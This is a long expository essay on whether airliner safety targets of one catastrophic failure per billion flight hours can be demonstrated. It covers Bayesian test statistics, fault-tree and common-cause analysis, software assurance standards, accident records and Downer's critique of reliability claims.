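So far the test has been the only evidence, but engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The engineers start with a "prior", a set of beliefs about how likely each possible failure rate is, and revise it using the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini first take an observer who knows almost nothing and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will survive another t hours is:

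t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand failure-free hours give an even chance of another thousand, a 10 per cent chance of another 9,000 and about one chance in a million of another 10^9. To have an even chance of 10^9 failure-free hours ahead, the observer must already have seen 10^9. Littlewood and Strigini admit that the prior behind these figures is unrealistic, but it is not unduly pessimistic compared with ordinary statistics, since it also gives 95 per cent confidence in a rate below 3/T.

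They then ask how strong a prior would have to be to make a short test sufficient. In their example, a thousand-hour test must establish an even chance of surviving a million hours. Before the test, one prior that would just suffice already gives a 45.8 per cent chance of surviving that long, and another gives 49.9 per cent. The test adds about four percentage points in the first case and a tenth of a point in the second, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior.

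For a target of 10^-9, the prior would have to give a very low probability to the engineers being badly wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, illustrates this with invented figures. If 90 per cent of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of 10^-7 per flight and the other 10 per cent have one of 10^-2, a passenger on a new type faces a risk of about 10^-3, almost all of it from the worse group. By the same arithmetic, if engineers are sure that a system fails no more than once in a million hours even if their main analysis is wrong, they can conclude that the expected rate is no higher than 10^-9 only if the chance that the analysis is wrong is below about one in 1,000.

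With Strigini's figures, such a fallback would cut the passenger's risk from 10^-3 to about 10^-5 if the engineers could show that even the bad types had a probability of 10^-4 instead of 10^-2. Long service without surprises would gradually reduce the remaining doubt, but a new type enters service before that evidence exists.

A strong prior might come from the success of earlier products made by the same methods. If all of n earlier products met the target, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the probability that the next one will also meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent takes 98 out of 98. Confirming each success would take billions of hours of service. The calculation also depends on the new product being comparable to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar enough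 to building fly-by-wire controls, and nobody had a measure of similarity that could answer this.

Manufacturers can strengthen the argument by changing a proven design in small steps. This works best when the parts interact in simple ways, so that improving one cannot make another worse. In large programs, corrections may eventually do as much harm as good.

Mathematical proof has more potential, because a program proved free of faults needs no failure rate. But a proof can contain a mistake, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may omit something that matters in flight. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of none that qualified yet. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they report that the tools had improved, but that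 nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such figures, an engineer has little basis to decide how much a proof should add to the prior.

Littlewood shows how partial confidence that a system is perfect might still be useful. Suppose a complex safety system fails once in 10,000 demands, and a much simpler backup has a 99 per cent chance of containing no faults. If the backup's chance of being imperfect is independent of the main system's failures, the two together fail at most once in a million demands. Assuming this independence is more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently, but it still has to be justified. The resulting failure rate is also a thousand times higher than 10^-9.

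Good methods, a clean test and a careful proof together would justify more confidence than any one of them alone. Littlewood and Strigini thought the gain would be modest, partly because nobody knew how far the different kinds of evidence overlapped. They were writing about the limits of what engineers could know before a system entered service, and a system might well achieve 10^-9 even if nobody could show it by then.

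### Whether the test resembles service

All these calculations also assume that test conditions match those in service. Suppose a particular combination of weather and sensor readings occurs once in ten million flight hours and always makes the system fail. The system's failure rate is then at least 10^-7 per hour, a hundred times the limit. If the testers never reproduce that combination, the system can pass a test of any length.

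Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the test inputs must have the same distribution as those in service, not just a similar one. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that is switched on by a special combination of inputs. The normal operating record would contain no examples of this mode. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produced that combination, the software would stop performing its normal function, even though every other input matched the record.

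Engineers may also be wrong about which conditions matter. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that it had deliberately avoided making its software depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

A test can accumulate many hours without covering the conditions that trigger a fault. In the Boeing 787's generator control units, a counter overflowed only after 248 days of continuous power. A manufacturer could test 4.2 million units for 30 days each, collect more than 3 × 10^9 failure-free hours and never find the fault. The fault violated the 3/T rule's assumption of a constant failure rate, under which an hour on a new unit counts as much as an hour on one that has been running for months.

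The experts who assessed the protection software at Sizewell B had extensive tests, but these did not match the pattern of real demands. According to Littlewood, the experts could not calculate a failure probability directly from the tests. They agreed that the evidence as a whole supported one failure in 1,000 demands instead of the one in 10,000 originally required, and a review of the plant's safety case found that this was enough.

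Faster computers have made the number of hours less of an obstacle than in 1993. If 10,000 computers each simulated flight a thousand times faster than real time, they would complete 3 × 10^9 hours in less than two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge this progress, but argue that it shifts the doubt to the equipment that generates the test conditions and the "oracle" that decides whether each answer is right. If the oracle is based on the same misunderstanding as the program, it will count a failure as a success. Simulating the software also provides no evidence about corroded connectors or chafed wiring.

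They also rejected the fixed limits, such as 10^-4 or 10^-5 per demand, that other writers had attributed to their 1993 paper. How much a test can show depends on the system and on the evidence available about it. For a simple device with a few known inputs, a simulation might be convincing. For an airliner's flight controls, the two-week simulation would be only as good as its designers' knowledge of every condition the aircraft might meet.

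### What the regulators required

When the FAA issued its 1988 circular, section 25.1309 required manufacturers to show compliance mainly by analysis, with ground, flight or simulator tests where necessary. Those tests could establish, for example, whether a crew could control the aircraft after a particular failure. Regulators did not ask manufacturers to demonstrate the one-in-a-billion figure by testing.

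The circular exempted manufacturers from testing conditions they already assumed to be catastrophic. By itself, this mainly meant that a manufacturer who accepted that losing a system would destroy the aircraft did not have to prove it by test. But the circular also did not require the manufacturer to measure the probability of the complete condition. The manufacturer could calculate it from the failure rates of components.

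The statistics also support the FAA's view that a clean service record "can never be enough" to dismiss a catastrophic single failure. Even 90 million failure-free hours would leave an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 × 10^-8 per hour. The FAA gave service experience more weight for a complete system. Engineering judgement based on the service record of nearly identical systems was sometimes sufficient if that record showed no potentially catastrophic defects.

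The committee that wrote DO-178B, aviation's software standard, looked for a way to quantify the errors left after checking. It concluded that no existing method was trustworthy enough, so it set no numerical requirement for software. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounted to requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting a method that could not demonstrate it. Some readers called that a caricature. Others used the same mathematics to defend the standard, arguing that nobody could reasonably demand an impossible test.

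The defenders were right about the test, but that does not answer the objection. If 10^-9 reflects a judgement about acceptable risk to passengers, it should apply equally to crashes caused by software and those caused by a broken pump. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design systems so that safety does not depend on software being that reliable. They cited guidelines for the British nuclear industry, under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs better protection must also have a separate safety system.

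Butler and Finelli thought the choice was either to relax the requirement to a level that tests could reach or to give up trying to establish it by experiment, and they found neither option appealing. The FAA had already taken the second course for hardware, but its method at least started from failure rates that engineers could measure. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10^-5 per hour with 95 per cent confidence takes only 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 units can supply in about four months. The probability that two independent parts with that rate will both fail in the same hour is 10^-10. The manufacturer can test the parts, but it has to use fault trees and close examination of the design to argue that they fail independently.

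## What manufacturers show in place of a test

The manufacturer submits a safety assessment instead of testing a complete system for billions of hours. The assessment is a structured argument that starts with what the aircraft has to do and works down to the failure rates of its parts. The FAA describes a typical assessment in its 2024 circular and refers manufacturers to two handbooks from the engineering body SAE International. ARP4761 explains the methods of analysis, and ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems.

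### From functions to a fault tree

Engineers consider functions before equipment. For example, the function of the system that moves the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, is to control pitch. The elevators might stop responding, respond only partly, or move without a command. Rushby notes that a malfunction or an unintended action is often more serious than a simple loss of function.

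The engineers then work out how each of these would affect the aircraft, the crew and the passengers, and assign it a severity class. The FAA calls this step a functional hazard assessment and wants manufacturers to do it early and update it as the design develops, because the result determines how much protection the design needs. Engineers also have to consider functions together, since failure conditions that are minor or major individually can be catastrophic in combination.

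Suppose losing all pitch control would be catastrophic, and the designers propose two electronic channels, either of which can move the elevators alone. To check whether this design could meet the limit, engineers draw a fault tree with the loss of pitch control at the top. Below it they put the events that could cause it, connected by gates. Under an AND gate, every event has to happen to cause the failure above, so engineers multiply the probabilities if the events are independent. Under an OR gate, any one event is enough, so they add the probabilities, which is accurate when these are small.

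In this tree, pitch control is lost only if channels A and B both fail. Each channel fails if its processor, power supply, sensor or wiring fails. If these four parts fail at 4, 3, 2 and 1 times 10^-6 per hour, the channel fails at 10^-5 per hour. Engineers can measure rates of this size in service or on a test bench.

In a second method, failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects on the system and the aircraft. The results supply the events at the bottom of the fault tree. According to the FAA, engineers cannot exhaustively analyse every element of a modern microcircuit, so they often analyse blocks of circuitry by function. They can make up for the lost detail with pessimistic assumptions, for example that every failure of a block causes the condition they are studying.

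Such an analysis usually covers only the dominant ways a part can fail, and a rarer one may matter more. The FAA gives the example of an intermittent short circuit in a monitored signal path, which could prevent the monitor from detecting a fault. The agency suggests using the fault tree to find places where such an obscure failure could defeat an otherwise fail-safe design.

A real fault tree contains many combinations of failures that lead to the top event. An exact calculation must account for overlaps between them, and MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* points out that for 30 combinations the full formula has over a billion terms. Engineers often just add up the probabilities of the combinations, which is safe because the sum never understates the risk.

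Once the design is final, the engineers repeat the assessment for each system, then examine the aircraft's systems together. In its report, the manufacturer has to justify each severity class, give the source of each failure rate and list any maintenance checks or crew actions that the result depends on.

### One design, several answers

For a one-hour flight that starts with both channels working, the probability of losing both is 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10, one-tenth of the limit. The table shows how this probability changes with the assumptions when each channel's failure rate stays the same.

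| Assumption | Calculation | Probability per flight hour of losing every channel |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent channels | 10^-5 × 10^-5 | 10^-10 |
| Two channels; one failure in 100 disables both | 10^-5 × 1/100 | About 10^-7 |
| Two independent channels; one can fail unnoticed for 1,000 hours | 10^-5 × 1/200 | 5 × 10^-8 |
| Three independent channels | 10^-5 × 10^-5 × 10^-5 | 10^-15 |
| Three channels; one failure in 100 disables all three | 10^-5 × 1/100 | About 10^-7 |

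In the second row, the two channels are not quite independent. They might share a cooling fan, for instance, or a connector that lets in water. This small dependence makes the result a thousand times worse and puts the design a hundred times over the limit.

The third row involves a latent failure. Just after a check, the hidden channel is almost certainly working. Just before the next check, 1,000 hours later, the probability that it has failed is about 10^-5 × 1,000, or 1 in 100. The average over the interval is half of that, 1 in 200, which explains the factor of one half in the MathPages calculation. The FAA's worked example uses the full interval, which is more cautious and would give 10^-7 here.

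A hidden failure is fairly easy to deal with once engineers know about it. Checking the channel every 20 hours would bring the average down to 10^-9, and a monitor that reports the failure at once would bring it close to 10^-10. A shared cause is harder to remove. A third channel improves the calculated figure 100,000-fold if the channels are independent but, as the last two rows show, makes almost no difference if the same faults disable all of them.

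Engineers calculate the very small failure rates by multiplying larger ones that they have observed. If a part and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, multiplying the two rates gives a failure of both once in ten billion hours, which is too rare for anyone to have observed. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy and regulation, argues that backups matter so much to regulators because they let engineers claim a reliability far beyond what a laboratory could show, as well as making systems more reliable.

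The claim therefore depends more on the channels failing independently than on accurate failure rates. If both channels fail three times as often as the engineers think, the result rises to 9 × 10^-10, which still meets the limit. But if more than about one failure in 10,000 disables both channels, the result exceeds the limit.

### The search for shared causes

Since engineers can't measure independence to this standard, they look for reasons it might not hold. The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and divides the search into three studies. The table shows how they apply to the two pitch channels.

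| Study | What engineers examine | A problem it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Zonal safety analysis | Everything installed in one area of the aircraft, including how it is mounted and maintained | The cables of both channels run through the same bracket, below a hydraulic pipe |
| Particular-risk analysis | Events outside the system, such as fire, a bird strike, a burst tyre or lightning | Debris from one tyre could cut the wiring of both channels |
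| Common-mode analysis | Errors in specification, design, manufacture, installation or maintenance that affect several parts | Both channels contain the same faulty batch of chips, or the same mechanic services both and makes the same mistake |

If engineers find a shared cause, they can remove it or add it to the fault tree as an event with its own probability. Any shared cause they miss is effectively given a probability of zero. The studies end with a judgement that the remaining dependence is acceptable, and give no estimate of how many failures the channels might still share.

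Engineers can miss a shared cause of failure because nobody has thought of it. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost power in all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash. The crew restarted the engines after descending out of the cloud. According to Downer, the industry had considered a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. Multiplying the failure rates of the four engines would have supported that advice, because the calculation would not have included volcanic ash.

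They can also know about a risk and misjudge the protection against it. The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 had three hydraulic systems, each with its own backup pumps and fluid, and its designers had tried to protect the aircraft from engine fragments. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three systems. The pilots regained some control by varying the power of the other two engines, and some passengers survived the crash landing.

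Downer quotes the industry's reason for having dismissed this possibility, which was that any "knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude" that it would not happen. The FAA's 2024 circular uses almost the same words for single failures that a manufacturer may treat as impossible. The DC-10 accident shows that experienced people can agree on such a conclusion and be wrong. That doesn't make allowing this exception unreasonable, since engineers can't design against every imaginable event.

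### Three computers at Taipei

On 14 June 2020 a China Airlines Airbus A330 landed at Songshan airport in Taipei with 87 people on board, according to the Aviation Safety Network. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) reports that the three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously at touchdown, which disabled the thrust reversers, the automatic brakes and the ground spoilers (wing panels that help to slow the aircraft). The pilots quickly applied full manual braking and stopped about 30 feet (9 metres) before the end of the runway, and nobody was hurt.

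A workshop later examined one of the computers and found nothing wrong with it. AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020, all primary computers*, which reproduces findings from the Taiwanese investigation, attributes the recorded fault to a comparison between the computer's command and monitoring channels, not to a hardware failure. In Airbus's design, one channel calculates the commands, the other checks them, and the computer drops out if the two disagree by too much. This is a sensible response to a broken processor, because another computer can take over, but it gives little protection when the other computers run the same software and meet the same conditions at the same moment.

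Airbus reviewed its records and found no other triple failure at touchdown on A330s and A340s. The aircraft with the same electrically controlled rudder had made 8.7 million flights, totalling 44.3 million flight hours. One event in 8.7 million landings is a rate of about 10^-7 per landing, although a single event is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 × 10^-9 to 6 × 10^-7. If each computer failed independently on one landing in 10,000, the calculated probability of losing all three would be 10^-12, about 3,000 times lower than the bottom of that range.

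The incident is evidence that backup computers can fail together in an aircraft with a long and apparently clean record. It does not show that the A330 broke the 10^-9 limit, because the limit applies to catastrophic failure conditions and the pilots could still stop the aircraft on this landing. The severity of the same failure would depend on the length of the runway, how wet it was and how quickly the crew reacted.

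Other systems have failed in the same way. On the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996, a number grew too large for the software in the guidance unit, which shut down as designed. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down moments earlier for the same reason, and the rocket was lost. Ashmore and colleagues also describe a military aircraft, with dozens already in service, whose computers all failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The pilot didn't notice, and engineers found out only because a weapons test required them to record extra data. Some shared failures may therefore never appear in service records.

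### Different equipment for the same job

Designers can reduce the risk of shared errors by using channels that differ. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has two types of flight control computer, with different processors and from different manufacturers. Each type has separate software for its command and monitoring channels, so there are four programs. On one flight before 1993, the air conditioning failed and the aircraft lost both computers of one type, which came from a batch with a part that couldn't tolerate the heat. The other type took over, but two more computers from the same batch might well have failed too.

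Boeing's 777 has three identical primary flight computers, each containing three "lanes" with different processors. The safety requirement for the computers was 10^-10 per flight hour. Separate teams wrote the lanes' software, but on an earlier project, the 7J7, Boeing had found that such teams asked so many questions about the requirements that they were no longer independent. According to Ashmore and colleagues, most of the differences between the 777's lanes come from the processors and from the compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions.

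Knight and Leveson's experiment had already shown that programmers working apart can make related mistakes. Separate programming also doesn't help if every team starts from the same wrong requirement. Airbus therefore treated its four programs as an extra precaution and didn't relax the quality required of any of them. DO-178C, the current edition of aviation's software standard, similarly treats separate programs as an extra precaution, because engineers usually can't measure how different two programs are or how much protection that difference gives. Ashmore and colleagues found no agreed way to measure this in academic research or in other industries' standards.

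### Software levels and required activities

Unlike a pump, which may fail at any time because its parts wear out, a faulty program fails every time it meets a particular combination of inputs and internal state (Rushby, 1993, *Critical System Properties*). Engineers can still speak of the program's failure rate because those combinations turn up unpredictably in service.

The FAA does not expect manufacturers to count the errors left in software. It says in its 2024 circular that engineers could once find design errors by testing a simple system exhaustively. In a complex, highly integrated system, they may be unable to identify every state, or there may be too many to test. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product.

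Manufacturers follow ARP4754, currently in its B revision, to check that the requirements for the aircraft and its systems are complete and correct and that the design meets them. DO-178C covers the software and DO-254 the complex electronic hardware. The separate check of requirements matters because DO-178C is mainly a means of checking that a program does what its requirements specify. If the requirements call for the wrong behaviour, a program can satisfy the standard and still endanger the aircraft.

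The functional hazard assessment determines how strict the work has to be. The next table lists the software levels in DO-178B, the 1992 edition, with Rushby's count of the objectives at each level. The last column gives the probability limit for a failure condition of the same severity.

| Software level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives in DO-178B | Limit for the failure condition, per flight hour |
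|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 10^-9 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 10^-7 |
| C | Major | 57 | 10^-5 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 10^-3 |
| E | No effect on safety | None | None |

The standard's objectives cover planning, writing and checking the software, controlling changes to it, and quality assurance. Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For some objectives, people outside the development team must do the checking. The standard leaves the choice of method largely to the developer.

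One objective at level A requires tests to show that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program allows the thrust reversers to open only if the wheels are on the ground and at least one of two height readings is near zero. Showing this for all three conditions takes four tests, while trying every combination would take eight, and the difference grows quickly with the number of conditions.

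Rushby identifies three benefits of this objective. It makes the testing thorough. It forces developers to write very detailed requirements, because they must derive the tests from those requirements. It also exposes code that no requirement calls for, which might otherwise run unexpectedly in flight. The standard doesn't state such purposes, so a manufacturer that proposes another method could match one benefit and lose the other two without anyone noticing.

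None of these activities produces a failure probability. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, shows that DO-178C mentions software reliability models only in a section on alternative methods, along with exhaustive input testing and the use of a product's service history.

### The dispute over process evidence

The main argument for development assurance is that it deals with software errors in the only practical way, by making them less likely and putting the most effort where an error would do the most harm. A made-up failure rate would not improve safety, and might reduce it if designers relied on the number and left out a backup.

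Supporters can also point to the safety record. In 2011 Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error, although there had been lesser accidents and incidents. Software had also made flying safer by enabling improved terrain warning systems, which had largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots fly a sound aircraft into the ground. Such accidents had previously caused half of all aviation deaths.

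It is harder to tell how much of this success is due to the standard. Rushby considers its requirements sound, but also credits the conditions in which it is used. The industry investigates accidents thoroughly, changes designs slowly and buys from a few experienced suppliers. Aircraft manufacturers work closely with those suppliers, and engineers approved by the FAA review the software throughout its development, although they work for the companies under review. A new industry that adopted the same objectives without these conditions might get much worse results.

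A good record also does not establish a failure rate for the next program, because many earlier programs accumulated the failure-free hours and a new one starts with none.

The central objection is that nobody has shown how the activities lead to the probabilities. All the objectives concern correctness, and the higher levels require more of them. Rushby calls this a "conundrum" and asks how more evidence of correctness provides assurance of a lower failure rate. In the table, the limit on the failure condition becomes a hundred times stricter between levels B and A, while the standard adds one objective and more independent checking. There is no evidence that these additions make failures a hundred times rarer, though they may be a sensible use of a developer's time.

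Rushby finds the beginnings of an answer in work by Antonia Bertolino and Lorenzo Strigini and by Littlewood. They suggest treating evidence of correctness as evidence that a program contains no dangerous faults at all. More checking then raises the chance that the program is perfect, which lowers the expected failure rate:

expected failure rate = chance that the program is faulty × failure rate if it is faulty

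If a faulty version would fail no more than once in 100,000 hours, engineers would have to be 99.99 per cent sure that the program has no dangerous faults to reach 10^-9 failures per hour. The formula explains why extra checking could reduce the failure rate, which counters the claim that correctness and reliability are unrelated. But it requires a figure for the chance that the program is perfect, and neither the FAA nor the software standard gives one for any level.

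Regulators could begin to fill this gap by recording how often dangerous faults are found in programs approved at each level. If level A programs had far fewer than level B programs of similar size and use, that would be evidence that the additional work for level A reduces faults. But showing that 9,999 out of 10,000 level A programs are free of such faults would take far more programs than the industry has ever written for airliners.

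## Whether the service record bears the number out

Nobody could test the target before certification, so the closest substitute is the record of accidents in service. Large jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025 and about 1.97 billion between 1959 and 2025, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). That is enough flying to check the total of 10^-7 per hour that the derivation allowed for all system failures together, but not enough to check 10^-9 for a single failure condition.

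### Accidents to large jets

The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives a rate of 1.03 per million for jets alone. Most of these accidents killed nobody. Ten of the 36 accidents on Boeing's list for the year were tail strikes, in which the rear of the fuselage scraped the runway.

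The number of fatal accidents differs by source. The table compares IATA's figures with Boeing's and with those in Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026).

| 2025 | IATA | Airbus | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft covered | Jets and turboprops | Western-built jets carrying more than 40 passengers | Jets above 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes), except those built in China or the former Soviet Union |
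| Flights | 38.7 million | 35.2 million | 33.1 million |
| Fatal accidents | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Fatal accidents per million flights | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Part of the difference comes from a Boeing 787 that lost engine thrust and crashed just after taking off from Ahmedabad in June, killing 260 people. IATA counts the crash. The two manufacturers leave it out because they published before investigators had settled the cause, so Boeing's table of accidents by type still shows no 787 destroyed.

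Three fatal accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, so it is better to use a decade of data. Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025, and its regional tables classify five of them (16 per cent) as system or component failure. Bond cites an older study that found that design was a factor in 47 of 728 preventable accidents between 1985 and 2004, or about 6 per cent. The regulators' guess of 10 per cent lies between the two, although neither figure measures quite the same thing as the one used in the derivation.

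The classification of individual accidents is also debatable. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after the same automatic function repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing's table for eastern and southern Africa lists one fatal accident, the second of these crashes, with 157 deaths, and classes it as a system failure. The table for Asia and the Pacific has no system failures, so the first crash must be in another category. That is probably loss of control, since Boeing's description, reproduced by the Flight Safety Foundation, includes the words "control of the airplane was lost". In other respects the system failure category is too wide for this purpose. Airbus defines it to include faulty manufacture and maintenance, and it covers parts that section 25.1309 leaves to other rules.

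### The total budget

The derivation's figures are per flight hour, so comparing them with accident counts requires an estimate of the hours flown. Boeing's regional counts and rates imply about 285 million departures in the decade. If flights averaged 2.4 hours, as they did in 2025, that is roughly 675 million flight hours. The next table compares the accidents in those hours with the number expected at the derivation's rates.

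| | Accidents in 675 million hours | Rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents from all causes, at the rate the derivation assumed | 675 | 10^-6 |
| System failures, at the derivation's limit | 67 | 10^-7 |
| All fatal accidents, 2016–2025 | 31 | 4.6 × 10^-8 |
| System or component failures, as Boeing classifies them | 5 | 7 × 10^-9 |
| The same, adding the first 737 MAX crash and the Ahmedabad crash | 7 | 10^-8 |

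Airliners are well inside the budget. Fatal accidents from every cause, including pilots, weather and collisions, now occur at less than half the rate regulators were prepared to accept from system failures alone. Five accidents in 675 million hours are unlikely to come from a true rate above about 1.7 × 10^-8, a sixth of the budget. If the doubtful cases are included, the count rises to seven and the rate is still only about a tenth of the budget.

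The actual rate of catastrophic failures is so far below the total budget that either most failure conditions must be far below the individual limit, or there must be fewer of them than feared. This answers the worry that a modern airliner may have several hundred such conditions instead of 100.

The record cannot show which of these is true, or whether engineers calculated any of the probabilities correctly. The total could be very low even if their calculations were badly wrong, as long as the designs happened to be good.

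### One failure condition

Even if every jet since 1959 had carried the same system and it had never failed catastrophically, the record would be too short to demonstrate a rate of 10^-9 per hour with 95 per cent confidence. By the 3/T rule, 1.97 billion hours without a failure would give an upper bound of 1.5 × 10^-9 per hour. Those hours are actually spread over more than 30 types with different systems, so there is much less evidence about any one failure condition.

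A single crash doesn't show whether a failure condition met the limit either. On a type that flies 90 million hours in its life, a condition at the limit has about a 9 per cent chance of causing a crash. After one crash, the plausible range for the true rate runs from about 3 × 10^-10 to 6 × 10^-8 per hour, so the original estimate could have been right. Two crashes from the same condition would be much stronger evidence that the estimate was wrong, because a condition at the limit has only about a 0.4 per cent chance of causing two.

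A worldwide total can also hide a dangerous condition on one aircraft type. If a condition on a fleet of 1,000 aircraft had a probability of 10^-7 per hour, a hundred times the limit, it would cause about three crashes in ten years. Adding these to Boeing's five would raise the worldwide rate for system failures to 1.2 × 10^-8, still far below the budget. But passengers on that type would be at much greater risk than the regulations intend.

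### Downer's explanation

Airliners' strong safety record is surprising if nobody could demonstrate in advance that they would meet the target. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that experts should not be able to predict such reliability from tests and models, that airliners achieve it anyway, and that something other than the official method explains why. Downer (2024) expands the argument into a book, *Rational Accidents*.

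The first step is what philosophers call the problem of relevance. A test is informative only if it resembles the real world in every way that matters, and there is no complete list of those ways. Downer's example is a test that fires dead birds into a running jet engine. Engineers use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still argue about the species, number and speed of the birds. Calculations of redundancy have the same weakness, since they depend on judgements about whether failures are independent.

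Such doubts are acceptable in ordinary engineering, where an approximate model of a bridge or a telephone is good enough and most products work. But an engineer who claims that a system will fail less than once in a billion hours must have accounted for everything that could happen even that rarely. Downer calls the pursuit of such reliability a "march of nines" in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, an article on a later accident. To go from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent reliability, engineers have to understand events that occur once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10,000, and each further nine requires them to understand events ten times rarer.

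Downer then argues that regulators do not really rely on the calculation. In practice they look at how earlier aircraft performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and expect the new aircraft to be about as reliable as the old. Downer describes this as "actuarial more than it is predictive". Insurers estimate a driver's risk in much the same way, from the records of similar drivers.

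This works only if new aircraft resemble old ones, a condition Downer calls design stability. Manufacturers had strong commercial reasons to adopt fly-by-wire controls and composite materials, which save weight and therefore fuel, but they waited until military aircraft had used both for decades. Radically different shapes, such as an all-wing aircraft, could also bring savings, but no manufacturer has put one into airline service.

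Stability allows regulators to predict reliability, but it does not make aircraft more reliable. Aircraft improve because the industry investigates its failures and changes its designs, a habit that Downer, following the historian Edward Constant, calls recursive practice. After two Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators traced the cracks to the corners of the windows, a weakness that pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Boeing collects such lessons in a volume that its designers consult when they plan a new type of aircraft. These lessons tend to be specific, so a manufacturer that changes a design too much loses their benefit.

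So aviation's success does not transfer to other technologies. Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied to build up a comparable record, so their regulators must rely on the tests and models that, in Downer's view, aviation only claims to rely on.

### Concorde as a contrast

Downer uses Concorde as his example of what happens without design stability. It flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners, which required a new wing, heat-resistant alloys, unusual landing gear and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. British engineers and regulators developed the 10^-9 target for Concorde, so it had some of the most thorough numerical safety analysis of its time.

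Only 14 Concordes entered service. They made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003 and had one fatal accident, at Paris in July 2000. Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* describes how a strip of titanium on the runway started a chain of failures that killed 113 people. One crash in 50,000 flights is 20 per million. Boeing counts 520 fatal accidents in which the aircraft was lost in 998 million departures over the whole jet age, or 0.52 per million, so Concorde's rate was nearly 40 times as high. Downer concludes that Concorde was an order of magnitude less reliable than conventional airliners and that regulators should have refused to approve it.

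One crash is very little data for that conclusion. The 95 per cent range for Concorde's true rate runs from about 0.5 to 111 per million flights, so its lower end is close to the average for all jets. An aircraft with that average rate would have had a 2.6 per cent chance of at least one fatal crash in 50,000 flights. It is fairer to compare Concorde with aircraft of the same era, which had more accidents. Airbus, which puts Concorde in its second generation of jets, gives a final ten-year average of 1.11 fatal accidents per million flights for that generation. At that rate, the chance of at least one fatal crash would have been about 5 per cent. Concorde was probably more dangerous than other airliners, but its record doesn't show by how much.

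The same arithmetic undermines the opposite opinion, that Concorde had an excellent record until 2000. Even 50,000 flights without a crash would have left an upper bound of 60 crashes per million flights. The first 24 years were too small a sample to distinguish a very good airliner from a bad one.

A further difficulty is that debris on the runway caused the crash, rather than a random failure in one of Concorde's systems. Downer can reasonably reply that this supports the argument, because the designers had not protected the aircraft well enough against an ordinary hazard, and a more conventional design would have had more service experience behind it. But then the crash is evidence of a gap in the analysis, not of errors in the calculated probabilities for Concorde's systems.

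### How much the argument explains

Downer argues convincingly that tests and models can't establish 10^-9, as Littlewood and Strigini had argued on statistical grounds. The positive half of the argument is weaker. If regulators infer the reliability of a new type from its predecessors, the inference can be no stronger than the predecessors' record, and no family of aircraft has flown the three billion hours needed to support 10^-9. Service history can justify confidence that a new airliner will have about as few system accidents as the last one, but neither it nor the calculation can justify 10^-9 for each failure condition.

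Downer also writes that the accident rate implies critical systems run for more than a billion hours between failures. Boeing's five accidents come to one per 135 million hours for all of an airliner's systems together. If there are at least eight failure conditions, which is a safe assumption, the average for each is more than a billion hours between failures. A few conditions could still be much worse than the average.

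The newest aircraft are a harder test, because replacing control cables with computers (fly-by-wire) was one of the largest changes in the history of airliners. Airbus reports a ten-year average of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for fly-by-wire jets and 0.14 for the previous generation. Most of the reduction that Airbus credits to fly-by-wire is in loss-of-control accidents, which fell by 91 per cent because the computers can stop a pilot from stalling or overstressing the aircraft. Airbus has an interest in this comparison, as its aircraft made 79 per cent of the newer generation's flights. Newer aircraft may also fly for better airlines. Even so, accidents became rarer with fly-by-wire.

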